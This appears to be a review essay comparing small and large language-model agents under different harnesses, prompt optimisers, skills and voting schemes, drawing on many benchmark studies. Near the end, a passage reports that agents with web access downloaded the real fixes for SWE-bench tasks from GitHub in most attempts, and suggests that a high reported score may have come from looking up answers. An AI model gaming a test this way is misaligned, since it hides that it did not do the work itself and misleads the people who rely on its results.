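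The check added 1.5 percentage points to the success rate. The whole system scored 11 points above Opus alone, and the other 9.5 came from prompting and the rest of the harness. A company testing its own product has reason to report favourable results, and the score for Opus alone came from a public leaderboard rather than a matched run. The low catch rate is more believable because it is unflattering. For the model with p = 0.95, a check with the measured rates would raise ten-step success only from 60% to 65%.

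In another run, Dastidar had Opus check its own spreadsheets, and the number of rescued tasks fell from six to two. This suggests that a separate checker is worth having, though the numbers are small.

The formula also treats steps as independent, which understates the value of checking early. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026) describes an agent workflow for working out sales tax. If the agent misclassifies a transaction at the start, it may then choose the wrong country's rules, the wrong rate and the wrong exemptions. In the puzzles Guo and colleagues studied, models erred on 8.9% of steps that followed an error and 3.1% of steps that followed a correct step. Checking the first step can therefore prevent several later mistakes that might otherwise all have to be repaired at the end.

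### One small step per call, with voting

Taking the most common of many answers barely helped Gemma 3 12B keep a running total. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, had far more success with voting on the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for 20 disks takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. Strong reasoning models that write out the whole solution in one go usually fail beyond five or six disks.

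Their system, MAKER, uses a separate model call for every move. Each call receives the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and returns the next move and the resulting position. The software passes that position to the next call, so no call has to include a long history.

For each move, the software collects answers until one of them leads every other by k votes. If the model gives the right answer with probability p and all its wrong answers are the same, which is the worst case, the right answer wins with probability

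1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)ᵏ)

With p = 0.99 and k = 3, the vote goes wrong about once in a million moves, so the chance of completing the whole puzzle is only 34%. With k = 4, it goes wrong about once in 100 million moves, and the chance rises to 99%. A small increase in k has a large effect because the number of votes needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

Voting works best when each call covers a single move, because votes count towards the same answer only if they match exactly. If one call had to produce 1,000 moves, a model that gets each move right with probability 0.99 would get them all right about once in 23,000 attempts, so two correct answers would almost never appear in the same vote.

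Voting also fails if the model makes the same mistake each time. Meyerson and colleagues found that confused answers tended to be long or badly formatted. About 10% of answers longer than roughly 700 tokens were wrong, compared with about 0.1% of shorter ones. MAKER discards answers that are too long or in the wrong format instead of trying to repair them, which reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong.

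With k = 3 and GPT-4.1 mini, a cheap model without a reasoning mode, MAKER made all of the just over one million moves correctly. One move took 18 rounds of voting.

The method requires someone to know the steps in advance. Meyerson and colleagues put the winning strategy in every prompt, and the puzzle divides naturally into moves. They also used the correct moves beforehand to estimate each model's error rate and choose the model and the value of k, though not in the voting. They acknowledge that an ordinary program could solve the puzzle too. Their result shows that a cheap model can carry out a known procedure extremely reliably, which is useful in routine work but doesn't help when finding the procedure is the hard part.

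Voting also requires the right answer to be the model's most common answer at every step. Pushkin and Abbé (2026) tested this in *LEAD* on Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two rows of pieces swap places by sliding and jumping. OpenAI's o4-mini was nearly perfect on most moves, but with 12 or more pieces a side it got a few particular moves wrong more than half the time. More votes lower the accuracy on such moves. If p is 0.4, a single answer is right 40% of the time, but by the formula above a vote with k = 3 is right only 23% of the time.

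One solution lets the model look ahead. When its answers for a move disagree, the model writes out the next eight moves, starting from the current position and from the one before it, and the software counts the votes for the disputed move across these longer answers. A bad move sometimes leads to an obvious contradiction a few moves later, and the model can then correct the move. This allowed o4-mini to solve the puzzle with 13 pieces a side, while one-move calls failed beyond 11. But the model looks ahead only if its first answers disagree, so the software accepts a wrong move that the model chooses every time.

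Using several different models should in principle avoid shared mistakes, and Pushkin and Abbé found that different models struggled with different moves. The benefit may be smaller on realistic questions. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) tested three models that were each about 82% accurate at deciding how real-world bets had turned out. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been right 91% of the time. The errors were correlated (0.53 to 0.69), and voting raised accuracy by only about one percentage point.

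### Searching for better instructions automatically

Writing a good plan by hand takes many rounds of trial and error. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, automate this. Their program needs some example tasks, a way to score the results and a starting prompt, which can be a single sentence. It divides the examples into a training set and a validation set, scores the starting prompt on every validation example, and then repeats these steps:

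1. **Run.** It picks a prompt from the pool and runs the system on a few training examples. It saves the complete record (the trace), including the model's reasoning, its tool calls and any comments from the scoring program, such as a compiler's error message.
2. **Read the traces.** A language model receives the prompt, the traces and the scores, and works out what went wrong.
3. **Rewrite.** The same model writes a new version of the prompt. If the system uses several prompts, it changes one at a time.
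4. **Test.** The program runs the new prompt on the same few examples and discards it unless the average score has gone up.
5. **Keep.** A prompt that passes runs on the whole validation set and joins the pool.

When it has used up its budget of runs, the program returns the prompt with the highest average validation score.

The choice of which prompt to improve next is the unusual part. The obvious choice is the one with the best average, but then the search can get stuck refining a single approach. GEPA instead keeps any prompt that is the best on at least one example, unless another prompt does at least as well everywhere and better somewhere. Here is an invented pool of three prompts for the equipment task, with 1 for success and 0 for failure:

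| | Within budget | Needs the reserve | Two managers ask | Over budget even with the reserve | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 75% |
| Prompt B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 25% |
| Prompt C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% |

GEPA drops C because A does everything C does and more. It keeps B, despite its low average, because only B handles the last case. A leads on three examples and B on one, so the next round has a 75% chance of rewriting A and a 25% chance of rewriting B. A later rewrite of B might keep its handling of the reduction policy and fix the rest.

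Agrawal and colleagues tested this rule on four benchmarks with Qwen3 8B. The rule raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 when the program always improved the best prompt and 5.1 when it kept the top four. On a test of following instructions, the model scored 6.5 points lower after the program always improved the best prompt than it did with the starting prompt.

The improved prompts contain knowledge that applies throughout a task. For one system that answers questions by searching twice, the starting prompt only told the model to write a second search query from the question and a summary of the first results. The final prompt explains that the first search usually covers only one of the things in the question, and that the second should look for what is missing. For example, if the summary gives the population of a small parish but the question is about the whole region,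 the model should search for the region.

Chen, Wang and Chen (2026) note in *AdaGEPA* that a new prompt can do better on a handful of examples but score no higher than the old one on the full validation set, because the rewrite fixed the few errors in those examples and disrupted something that already worked. GEPA also picks its training examples without considering the current prompt's weaknesses. AdaGEPA replaces at most one example in each batch, which usually has three, with one that targets a known weakness. Its average validation scores were higher than GEPA's on all six benchmarks for the same number of runs.

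The same search can rewrite software. Yang and colleagues used GEPA's rule for choosing candidates but let Gemini 3.1 Pro edit the whole harness, which produced the repeated-message check. *Beneath the Surface* (2026) describes a GEPA run on Terminal-Bench 2 in which the winning version changed both the written guidance and the code that runs shell commands.

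## Have small models with better prompts overtaken larger ones?

Yes, several research groups have put a small model in a better harness and seen it score above a larger one on some tasks, sometimes by more than ten percentage points. In each case the larger model lacked some or all of these improvements, which usually included software as well as better prompts. Such uneven comparisons are common partly because, as *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* notes, studies usually vary only the harness or only the model.

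### Seven business tasks

The best evidence comes from Yang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, whose work includes the equipment task. They collected seven kinds of business task, with 100 cases of each (50 for the shop website). An automatic optimiser studied failures on 20% of the cases. They used another 20% to choose which harness to keep and the remaining 60%, which played no part in the search, for the final test.

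The researchers optimised a separate harness for each of three small open models on each task, searching three times and keeping the harness that did best on the second set of cases. They compared the results with those of Gemini 3.1 Pro in a generic harness. Google doesn't disclose Gemini's size. Every agent ran the test three times. The table gives each small model's score with the generic harness before the arrow and with the optimised harness after it. Scores above Gemini's are in bold.

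| Task | Gemini 3.1 Pro, generic harness | Gemma 4 26B-A4B | Qwen3-Coder 30B-A3B | Ministral 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit attendance and payroll | 96.5% | 91.7 → 95.7% | 23.7 → 73.7% | 0.2 → 63.3% |
| Approve equipment budgets | 97.3% | 75.0 → **98.3%** | 61.0 → 79.3% | 28.8 → 53.7% |
| Send alerts about low stock | 86.7% | 5.0 → 58.9% | 9.4 → **96.7%** | 0 → 0% |
| Find anomalies in sensor data | 98.9% | 5.0 → **99.4%** | 1.1 → 93.9% | 0 → 0% |
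| Write browser tests for a website | 85.7% | 9.9 → **98.1%** | 31.4 → **93.6%** | 0.4 → 22.3% |
| Manage a shop's website | 76.7% | 1.1 → 45.6% | 1.1 → 24.4% | 5.6 → 5.6% |
| Refactor code | 86.1% | 32.2 → 65.0% | 60.6 → 62.2% | 31.7 → 30.0% |
| Average | 89.7% | 31.4 → 80.2% | 26.9 → 74.8% | 9.5 → 25.0% |

No small model beat Gemini overall. Gemma came closest, with 89% of Gemini's average score. (The paper's abstract gives this ratio as 89.7%, apparently by mistake, since that is Gemini's own average.) On individual tasks, a small model finished ahead in five of the 21 combinations. Two of these are effectively ties, one on equipment budgets and one on sensor data, where Gemma led by a single attempt in 180. Qwen's 10-point lead on stock alerts and Gemma's 12-point lead on browser tests are harder to attribute to chance.

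Gemini was never given a harness optimised for it. Yang and colleagues argue that frontier models already do well with a general one. This holds for attendance, budgets and sensor data, where Gemini scored above 96%. But on stock alerts and browser tests it had 13 to 14 points left to gain, so an optimised harness could have erased both of the small models' clear wins. On browser tests, Gemma's harness included a hook that required the agent to get its tests running successfully. A similar check would probably have caught some of Gemini's mistakes too.

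On the shop website and refactoring tasks, no small model came within 20 points of Gemini. The website gap may be somewhat exaggerated because the researchers kept only cases that a frontier model could solve. They also found that harnesses helped less on tasks whose cases varied more, and refactoring requests vary widely.

Many of the small models' starting scores are so low that they are poor measures of ability. Qwen went from 1.1% to 93.9% on sensor data with no change to its parameters, so it could already do most of the work. It sometimes wrote tool calls in the wrong format, which may explain part of its low start. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* describes a similar problem in models from 0.75B to 4.7B. In 127 of 357 runs the agent produced none of the required files, and 85 of those runs ended normally, with no sign of an error. Such empty runs made up 6% of the total in a harness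 built for small models and 69% in a minimal one that offered only a command line. A large part of the gain from "better prompting" can therefore come from fixing a mismatch between a small model and software designed for a larger one.

### Thirteen benchmarks and a missing search tool

Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2026), in *EFFGEN*, built a general harness for small models instead of one harness per task. It rewrites prompts by fixed rules, such as splitting long sentences and turning instructions into bullet points. It also estimates how complex a request is before starting, divides complex requests into subtasks, and stores information from earlier in the conversation. The researchers tested it on 13 benchmarks of mathematics, programming, memory, factual questions and tool use. These are average scores for one model family:

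| Qwen2.5 size | Model alone | With EffGen | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 34.3% | 47.4% | 13.2 points |
| 3B | 43.6% | 56.8% | 13.2 |
| 7B | 50.8% | 63.1% | 12.3 |
| 14B | 54.5% | 66.4% | 11.9 |
| 32B | 58.3% | 71.0% | 12.7 |

The 7B model with EffGen beats the 32B model alone by 4.8 points on average, but the entire lead comes from SimpleQA, a factual test. The 7B model could search the web and got 76% right, while the 32B model had to answer from memory and got 14%. Both average 62.0% on the other 12 benchmarks. Every SimpleQA score is an even number, which suggests that the test had only 50 questions.

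Srivastava and colleagues also gave the 32B model the search tool with no other help, and it scored 38%, compared with 84% with the full harness. Access to the tool therefore explains only part of the improvement. They credit the rest to better search queries, better handling of the results and repeated searches when the first one fails.

The researchers conclude that small models benefit more from a well-designed harness. This holds when EffGen is compared with the best alternative at each size, since its lead falls from 13.2 points at 1.5B to 6.0 at 32B. However, EffGen's gain over the models alone is about the same at every size, and the 32B model's lead over the 7B model is 7.6 points without a harness and 7.9 with EffGen. The 32B model regains the lead even with AutoGen, a popular agent framework from another team, averaging 65.0%.

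In this harness, though, the small models gained mostly from better-organised text and the large ones mostly from better software. Removing the prompt rules lowered the 1.5B model's score by 11.2 points and the 32B model's by only 2.4. Removing the complexity estimate lowered the 1.5B model's score by 3.6 points and the 32B model's by 7.9.

### One attempt or many?

Most comparisons report the chance that a single attempt succeeds. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026, *Elicitation or Expansion?*) also ran each agent up to 128 times per task to test whether a better harness lets a model solve new tasks or only succeed more often on tasks it could already solve.

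On LawBench, the model reads a criminal case and names the charges. The harness only chooses the reference material and the wording of the prompt, so this isn't really an agent task. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B with an optimised harness beat gpt-oss-120B with the basic one by 16 points on a single attempt. After 64 attempts, the 20B model had solved 56 of the 100 cases at least once and the 120B model had solved 60. The optimised harness mostly made the 20B model more consistent, since 21.0 of the 25.1 points it added to the model's single-attempt score came from cases the model could already solve some of the time.

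HotpotQA, the multi-article question test, gave a similar result. Qwen3-8B with an optimised harness beat Qwen3-32B with the basic one overall, but not on the questions that the benchmark labels hard. The 8B model solved 73.2% of those at least once in 128 attempts, and the 32B model solved 78.0%. This is weak evidence of a firm limit, because the percentages imply only 41 hard questions and a difference of two. The 8B model also did not beat the 32B model on the hard questions with any of the 40 harnesses that the search produced in one run, but all of them were tested on the same 41 questions.

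The way answers are graded can also make a larger model look worse than a smaller one. Under HotpotQA's usual rule, an answer must match the reference text exactly. Asked which of two bands formed first, Qwen3-32B answered "Marcy Playground was formed first." and got no credit, because the reference answer was just the band's name. Under this rule, the 32B model scored below the 8B model even when both used the basic harness. When Kim, Seo and colleagues changed the scoring to accept correct answers inside longer sentences, the 32B model scored higher. In studies that keep the strict rule, a small model with a better harness may appear to overtake a larger model when the harness has only taught it the expected answer format.

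A company that runs each job once cares about the single-attempt score, so a 16-point lead there is useful even if it disappears over 64 attempts. Small models are also poor at picking out the good attempt among many. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) tested agents on 100 command-line tasks in a shared harness. Qwen3.5-9B succeeded on 42.0% of single attempts, against 72.8% for GLM-5.2, one of the strongest open models. Given 32 attempts, the 9B model solved 85.0% of the tasks at least once, which is above GLM-5.2's single-attempt score. But when the 9B model had to choose which of its 32 attempts to submit, it was right only 54.2% of the time. GLM-5.2, choosing from the same attempts, was right 64.6% of the time, still below its own single-attempt score.

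The larger model in this comparison did not get the extra attempts. When given 32 attempts, it solved 92.0% of the tasks at least once. On the harder Terminal-Bench 2.1, the best frontier system on the leaderboard scores 87.4% and the best small model scores 28.8%.

### Teams of small agents

Several small agents might together do work that one small agent cannot. Żywot, Chen and de Rijke (2026) tested this idea in *Can Small Agent Collaboration Beat a Single Big LLM?*, using Qwen3 models on 165 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants. In their first experiments, the best 4B model with tools answered 18.2% correctly, nine questions more than the 32B model without tools, which answered 12.7%. The 32B model lacked web search and code execution, which GAIA questions often require. With the same tools, it answered 25.5% correctly.

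A later version of the paper, *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?*, makes a fairer comparison. It compares a team in which an 8B model plays every role with a single 32B agent that uses the tools directly. The team's orchestrator writes a plan and sends small jobs to a web searcher, a programmer and a file reader, each of which returns a single response. The team and the 32B agent both scored 23.0% on GAIA. The team did better on AIME, a mathematics competition, and slightly worse on the science questions of GPQA and on MuSiQue, whose questions need facts from several documents. The abstract says that small teams "consistently outperform" larger single agents, but the tie on GAIA, the main benchmark, doesn't support that. The paper's conclusion that they can "match or exceed" larger agents is more accurate.

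The 32B agent had tools this time, but it lacked the team's helpers and structured memory. The team's orchestrator works from a short record of completed steps, while the single agent carries its entire history, including every raw search result. When Żywot and colleagues removed the record, the team's score fell from 55.0% to 36.7% on AIME and from 58.6% to 50.5% on GPQA, but only from 23.0% to 21.8% on GAIA. A single large agent could keep such a record too, so the 32B agent might also have gained from one. The researchers also found that the team's results depended mainly on the capacity of the orchestrator, which suggests that size still matters for the model that does the planning.

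In *Rethinking Scale*, Wang and Brorsson (2026) found much less benefit from teams of agents. They ran 27 open models, nearly all below 10 billion parameters, on 50 questions from each of 20 financial datasets. They tested each model in three setups: on its own; as a single agent with a calculator, Wikipedia and web search; and as a team with a supervisor and three specialists.

| Set-up | Questions that got a valid response | Relative quality gain over the model alone | Tokens per question |
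|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 99.7% | 0 | 2,356 |
| Single agent with tools | 79.9% | 4.85 | 8,040 |
| Team | 72.0% | 0.36 | 14,618 |

Teams used almost twice as many tokens as single agents and failed more often, usually because one agent did not hand the work over properly. The average quality gain of 4.85 is implausibly large for a typical dataset, since a gain of 1 means that the score doubled. A few datasets on which the model alone scored near zero could have produced it.

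The two studies probably disagree because their teams of agents worked differently. Wang and Brorsson's supervisor picks one specialist and passes on its answer, while the orchestrator in the GAIA study can assign one job after another and build on the results. Many of the financial questions also ask for a single label, such as whether a headline is positive, so there is little work to divide. Some of the models were also tiny, and the 270-million-parameter Gemma could not run as an agent on most tasks. Wang and Brorsson's results are evidence against using teams of small agents by default, but they tested no larger model, so the results don't show whether a single small agent with tools can overtake one.

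### Two wins that prove less

The developer itayinbarr's own report, *Honey, I Shrunk the Coding Agent*, describes little-coder, a harness for small models that run on a laptop. With it, Qwen3.5-9B solved an average of 45.56% of the 225 Aider Polyglot programming exercises over two runs. In Aider, the coding assistant the benchmark is named after, the same model solved 19.11% in one run. The gain is too large to be noise, since the model solved 69 exercises with little-coder that it missed with Aider, and only 11 with Aider that it missed with little-coder.

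Most of little-coder is software rather than prompt text. Its file-writing tool blocks the model from overwriting an existing file and directs it to edit the file instead, which happened on about 57% of the exercises. If the model reasons for more than 2,048 tokens, the harness stops it and makes it start on the solution. Other code repairs malformed tool calls and breaks up loops. The harness adds at most about 500 tokens of text per turn, made up of tool instructions and algorithm notes selected to fit the request. The developer didn't switch these parts off one at a time, so their separate contributions are unknown.

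The score is also higher than the public leaderboard entries for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 preview and gpt-oss-120B, but those models ran without little-coder. Besides adding special rules, little-coder lets the model work for up to 20 turns, reading files and revising its code, while Aider asks for a solution, runs the tests and allows one more try. A larger model would probably also do better with 20 turns than with two. Both OpenAI models date from 2025 and Qwen3.5 from 2026, so the comparison mixes the effect of the harness with that of a generation of progress in training.

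The weakest case is *Three Roles, One Model* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues, 2026), which tests Qwen3-8B on AppWorld, where an agent writes code to operate nine simulated apps. One copy of the model summarises the history, keeping passwords and access tokens word for word, another writes the next piece of code, and a third corrects that code. The corrector receives the code, the documentation and the latest error but none of the earlier conversation, so it can't copy old mistakes from it. This is a sensible way to address the self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues observed, but on long tasks the corrector sometimes invents an access token because it doesn't have the real one.

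The three-role harness raised the number of tasks the 8B model completed from 9 of 168 (5.4%) to 15 (8.9%), compared with 12 (7.1%) for DeepSeek-Coder 33B. The lead of three tasks is not statistically significant, as McClendon and colleagues acknowledge, and all 15 of the 8B model's successes were on the easiest of three levels. The 33B model's score comes from the benchmark's original evaluation, which did not use the harness. In that evaluation, Meta's Llama 3 70B completed 20.8% of tasks and GPT-4o completed 48.8%.

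The starting score is doubtful too. McClendon and colleagues cite another team whose Qwen3-8B, with no added memory, averaged 14.97% over four attempts at each AppWorld task, well above their own result with the harness. They attribute the difference to the number of attempts. But averaging over four attempts doesn't raise a score, as counting a task as solved if any attempt succeeds would. Something else in the set-up must differ. It may be the 12,000-token limit that McClendon and colleagues put on the model's input so that the model would fit on a single graphics card.

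## Does the larger model regain its lead when it gets the same help?

In most experiments that give a small and a large model the same skills, prompts or harness, the large one scores higher, and its lead grows more often than it shrinks. The exceptions include tests on which the large model has little room to improve, and a few rankings in which cheap models come first.

### Skills for both models

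The clearest matched comparisons come from *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of skills, which are folders of written procedure. It gives agents 87 jobs from eight fields, including finance, cybersecurity and natural science. By its estimates, a specialist would need at least an hour for all but six of the jobs, and more than four hours for 28 of them. Each job has an instruction written by a person, the data files it needs and a program that marks the result right or wrong.

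The agents attempt every task three times under each condition. In the first, they have only the instruction. In the second, the harness also provides skills written by people. The instruction never mentions them, so the agent has to find and open the right file itself. In the third, which the researchers ran for only three combinations of model and harness, the agent writes its own skills and then works from those alone.

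In the first version of the paper, from February 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 27.7% of tasks with skills, more than the 22.0% that Claude Opus 4.5 solved without them. But Opus solved 45.3% with the same skills. Haiku solved 11.0% without skills, so skills increased Opus's lead from 11.0 points to 17.6. Anthropic doesn't disclose either model's size, but Haiku is its cheapest tier and Opus was then its most expensive.

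These figures can be compared with each other but not with results from later versions of SkillsBench. The February version had 84 tasks and the current one has 87. According to BenchFlow's *SkillsBench v1.1*, a release note from the benchmark's maintainers, 14 tasks that need special credentials or don't work with its software are now excluded from the standard set. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) adds that some of the remaining tasks have new instructions or new skills, and warns against comparing scores across versions.

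The current version tests newer models, including four pairs of a cheaper and a more expensive model from the same developer. All eight ran in the same harness, OpenHands. The score before each arrow is without skills, and the score after it is with skills.

| Smaller or cheaper model | Larger or more expensive model | Lead without skills | Lead with skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, 16.0 → 20.1% | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 33.8 → 52.8% | 17.8 points | 32.7 points |
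| GPT-5.4 mini, 29.9 → 41.4% | GPT-5.5, 51.5 → 67.3% | 21.6 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, 27.5 → 44.7% | DeepSeek V4 Pro, 26.9 → 50.1% | −0.6 | 5.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, 33.5 → 47.2% | Claude Opus 4.7, 42.1 → 53.1% | 8.6 | 5.9 |

The larger model's lead grew in three of the four pairs. The two DeepSeek models, the only pair with published sizes (284B and about 1,650B), tied without skills, but the larger one did better with skills. The OpenAI models are from different generations, so some of GPT-5.5's lead comes from newer training.

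Opus 4.7's lead over Sonnet 4.6 shrank when both had skills, but the harness may be responsible. With skills, Opus 4.7 reached 61.2% in Anthropic's Claude Code, eight points more than in OpenHands. Sonnet 4.6 ran only in OpenHands, so the table doesn't show the gap in Claude Code.

Li and colleagues conclude that skills can let smaller models match larger ones that lack them. In their example, MiniMax M2.7 scored 34.9% with skills, while GLM 5.1 scored 32.7% without them. But GLM 5.1 gained more from skills than any other model tested, reaching 58.4%, 23.5 points ahead of MiniMax M2.7.

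On SkillsBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 19 points from skills in OpenHands and almost 25 in Google's own harness. This matters for the study of seven business tasks in the last section, which never gave the same model an adapted harness on the grounds that frontier models do well with a general one. Large models evidently lack some of what the skills contain, and they can't easily write it down themselves. GPT-5.5, Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 8 to 12 points lower with their own skills than with no skills. Some of these skills contained errors stated with confidence, and in other cases the agent never opened them.

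Skills added 28.8 points in natural science but only 11.6 in software engineering and 9.7 in mathematics, presumably because training data contains much more code and mathematics than laboratory procedure. When a task depends on a specialist's routine, a larger model is nearly as likely as a small one to lack it, but often carries it out better once given it.

Evaluating Evals' *SkillsBench Review*, a critique of the February version, argues that the average gain is probably an upper bound. Every skill file the reviewers examined was written by the same person as the task it helps with. One skill contains a script for comparing hedge funds' holdings between the second and third quarters of 2025, and the task asks about exactly those two quarters. In real use, an agent would often have only a skill written for a related job, or none. This criticism mainly affects the comparison between a small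 model with a skill and a large model without one, because most companies could not arrange help this good. It affects the matched comparison less, because both models get the same skill.

### Do weaker models gain more from skills?

In the current SkillsBench results, weaker models don't tend to gain more from skills than stronger ones, so giving both the same help doesn't generally narrow the gap. Across the 18 combinations of model and harness, the correlation between the score without skills and the points gained is about zero (−0.03). The weakest model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, gained least. GPT-5.5, the strongest, gained about the average in OpenHands, and most of the largest gains were among models with middling scores.

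Vals AI, a company that tests models independently of their developers, published the largest later set of runs in *SkillsBench* (2026). Its November 2026 leaderboard has 36 entries, nearly all run in OpenHands. Qwen 3.8 27B gained 19.0 points from skills and reached 38.1%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 21.2 and reached 49.1%. Subtracting the gains gives scores of 19.1% and 27.9% without skills, so skills widened Sonnet's lead from 8.7 points to 10.9.

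That two-point change is too small to interpret. Li and colleagues also ran the same Sonnet model in OpenHands, where it gained 13.6 points, almost eight fewer than in the Vals AI runs. Showing that one model benefits a few points more than another would take many more than three attempts per task.

Among the ten models in Vals AI's chart of gains, the correlation between starting score and gain is again weak (−0.17). The chart is sorted by gain, and the smallest gain shown is 17.6 points. If these are the top ten, the chart leaves out the models that gained least, which could include both the weakest and the strongest.

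The leaderboard also has the best evidence against the general pattern. With skills, OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 tiers scored higher the cheaper they were, with Luna at 60.5%, Terra at 58.9% and Sol at 54.1%. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash ranked first with 69.8%, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 61.6%, though at 552B parameters it is not a small model. Vals AI doesn't explain the reversal. Sol took 13 minutes per task on average and Luna about five, so a time limit could have lowered Sol's score. Extra capability may also stop helping on many of these tasks once a procedure is written down.

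In a test by Tessl (2026), a company that promotes agent skills, skills raised Claude Haiku 4.5's score from 61.2% to 84.3% and Claude Opus 4.7's from 80.5% to 94.5%, which cut Opus's lead from 19.3 points to 10.2. In points, this looks like the opposite of the SkillsBench results, but Opus had fewer than 20 points left to gain. The odds of success, which allow for this, improved by a factor of 3.4 for Haiku and 4.2 for Opus.

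Whether the gap narrows therefore depends partly on how hard the tasks are. On easy tasks, both models approach 100%, so the difference between them is small, and that may be all a buyer cares about. On hard tasks like those in SkillsBench, both have room to improve, and the stronger model tends to do so.

### The same prompt optimiser for both models

Databricks' *Building State-of-the-Art Enterprise Agents 90x Cheaper with Automated Prompt Optimization* reports a similar reversal with GEPA, which rewrites prompts automatically. The task was to extract structured records from business documents, some more than 100 pages long and some with more than 70 fields to fill in. This is closer to writing a single long answer than to an agent's work, but the comparison is unusually complete.

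Databricks first used GEPA to optimise the prompt for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. This raised its score by 4.3 points, to 2.2 above that of Claude Opus 4.1 with an ordinary prompt, which is the result in the headline. Databricks then ran GEPA on Opus as well, and Opus gained 6.4 points, putting it 4.2 points ahead of the optimised gpt-oss-120b.

From these three figures, we can calculate each score relative to gpt-oss-120b without help. With help, gpt-oss-120b scored 4.3 points higher. Opus scored 2.1 points higher without help and 8.5 points higher with it. Opus's lead therefore doubled from 2.1 points to 4.2 when both models got help. Claude Sonnet 4 gained 4.8 points from the same help, slightly more than gpt-oss-120b.

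Databricks sells prompt optimisation and helped develop GEPA, so it has an interest in reporting large gains. That doesn't obviously bias the comparison towards either model, since customers can optimise prompts for both. The post gives no margins of error, and a lead of two points could be noise. The larger model gained at least as much from the optimiser, though the headline suggests the opposite.

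Using a bigger model to optimise the prompt gave gpt-oss-120b little extra benefit. It scored highest with a prompt written by Claude Sonnet 4, but only 0.3 points lower when it rewrote its own prompts.

### How far can the harness alone move a score?

Many comparisons between small and large models use scores from different harnesses. If changing the harness can move the same model's score by ten points, a small model's ten-point lead may come entirely from the difference in harnesses.

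Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in three open-source coding harnesses (Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands) on 50 command-line tasks. Instructions, time limits and most of the system prompt were the same. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus solved 48%, 50% and 50% of the tasks, and MiniMax M2.5 solved 38%, 46% and 46%. With the same model, the harnesses were zero to eight points apart. The widest gap is four tasks, with a 95% range from zero to 18 points. The paper's breakdown of failures lists slightly fewer successes for some combinations of model and harness, which would make the widest gap ten points. Changing the model within a harness moved the score by 4 to 10 points, about as much as changing the harness.

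A study of this size is too small to separate a harness effect from luck. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) add the missing control by rerunning the same model in the same harness. They tested seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness whose only tool is a command line, on tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the set of real software bugs. On the 45 hardest tasks, repeating an identical run changed 13% of results from pass to fail or the reverse. Switching the harness also changed 13%, and switching the model changed 26%.

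Seven of the models ran in all three harnesses, so the results also show how the harness affects the gap between a 27B model and a leading commercial one. The table combines all runs on the 45 hard tasks.

| Harness | Qwen3.8-27B | Claude Opus 5.5 | Opus's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 44% | 81% | 36 points |
| mini-SWE-agent | 39% | 82% | 43 |
| OpenCode | 35% | 84% | 50 |

Opus led by a wide margin in every harness. On the remaining, easier tasks it led by roughly 14 to 23 points, though its scores there cover only the 391 tasks it finished in all three harnesses. No choice among these harnesses comes close to closing the gap between the models.

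The harness still matters more for some models than for others, and one that looks best with one model can be the worst for another. On the easier tasks, Qwen3.8-27B scored eight to nine points lower in OpenCode than in the other two harnesses. The likely reason is a limit on the length of each response. When the model reached that limit, Claude Code told it to continue, while OpenCode let the attempt end, and 33 of the 34 attempts that ended this way failed. Opus did no worse in OpenCode, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 14 points higher there than in mini-SWE-agent on the hard tasks.

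A poorly connected harness can lower scores far more. *How a Small Open Model Beat a Frontier LLM* (Sukhareva, 2026) describes a developer's attempt to reproduce Alibaba's published score of 53.5% for a Qwen model on SWE-Bench Pro. With only a command line, the agent scored about 28%. After the developer added a file-editing tool, it scored 50.7%, within the margin of error of the published figure. Sukhareva's account is second-hand, and the lack of an editing tool doesn't always lower scores. In Liu and Han's tests, both Qwen models did as well in mini-SWE-agent, which also lacks one, as in Claude Code. Liu and Han also cite a harness that scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one.

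Web access is another hidden difference. Agents could reach the internet in Liu and Han's early runs, and the DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the real fix from GitHub in 71% of their attempts. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off the network. Web access may also help explain some of the most surprising wins by small models. Sukhareva mentions an independent researcher who got 90.0% on SWE-bench Verified from Qwen3.6-27B in Claude Code, ten points above the published score of Sonnet 4.6. In Liu and Han's offline runs, the newer Qwen3.8-27B, also in Claude Code, solved about 75% of all the tasks. Either the independent researcher's version of the harness was much better than the standard one, or the agent had some other advantage, quite possibly that it could look up the answers.

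In these comparisons, models scored at most about five points higher in their own developer's harness than in another. Sukhareva reports that on Terminal-Bench 2.1, GPT-5.5 scored 83.1% in OpenAI's Codex and 78.0% in a neutral harness, while Opus 4.7 scored 68.9% in Claude Code and 66.1% in the neutral one. On the software tasks, Opus 5.5 did no better in Claude Code than in other harnesses on the hard set, and about two points better on the easier one.

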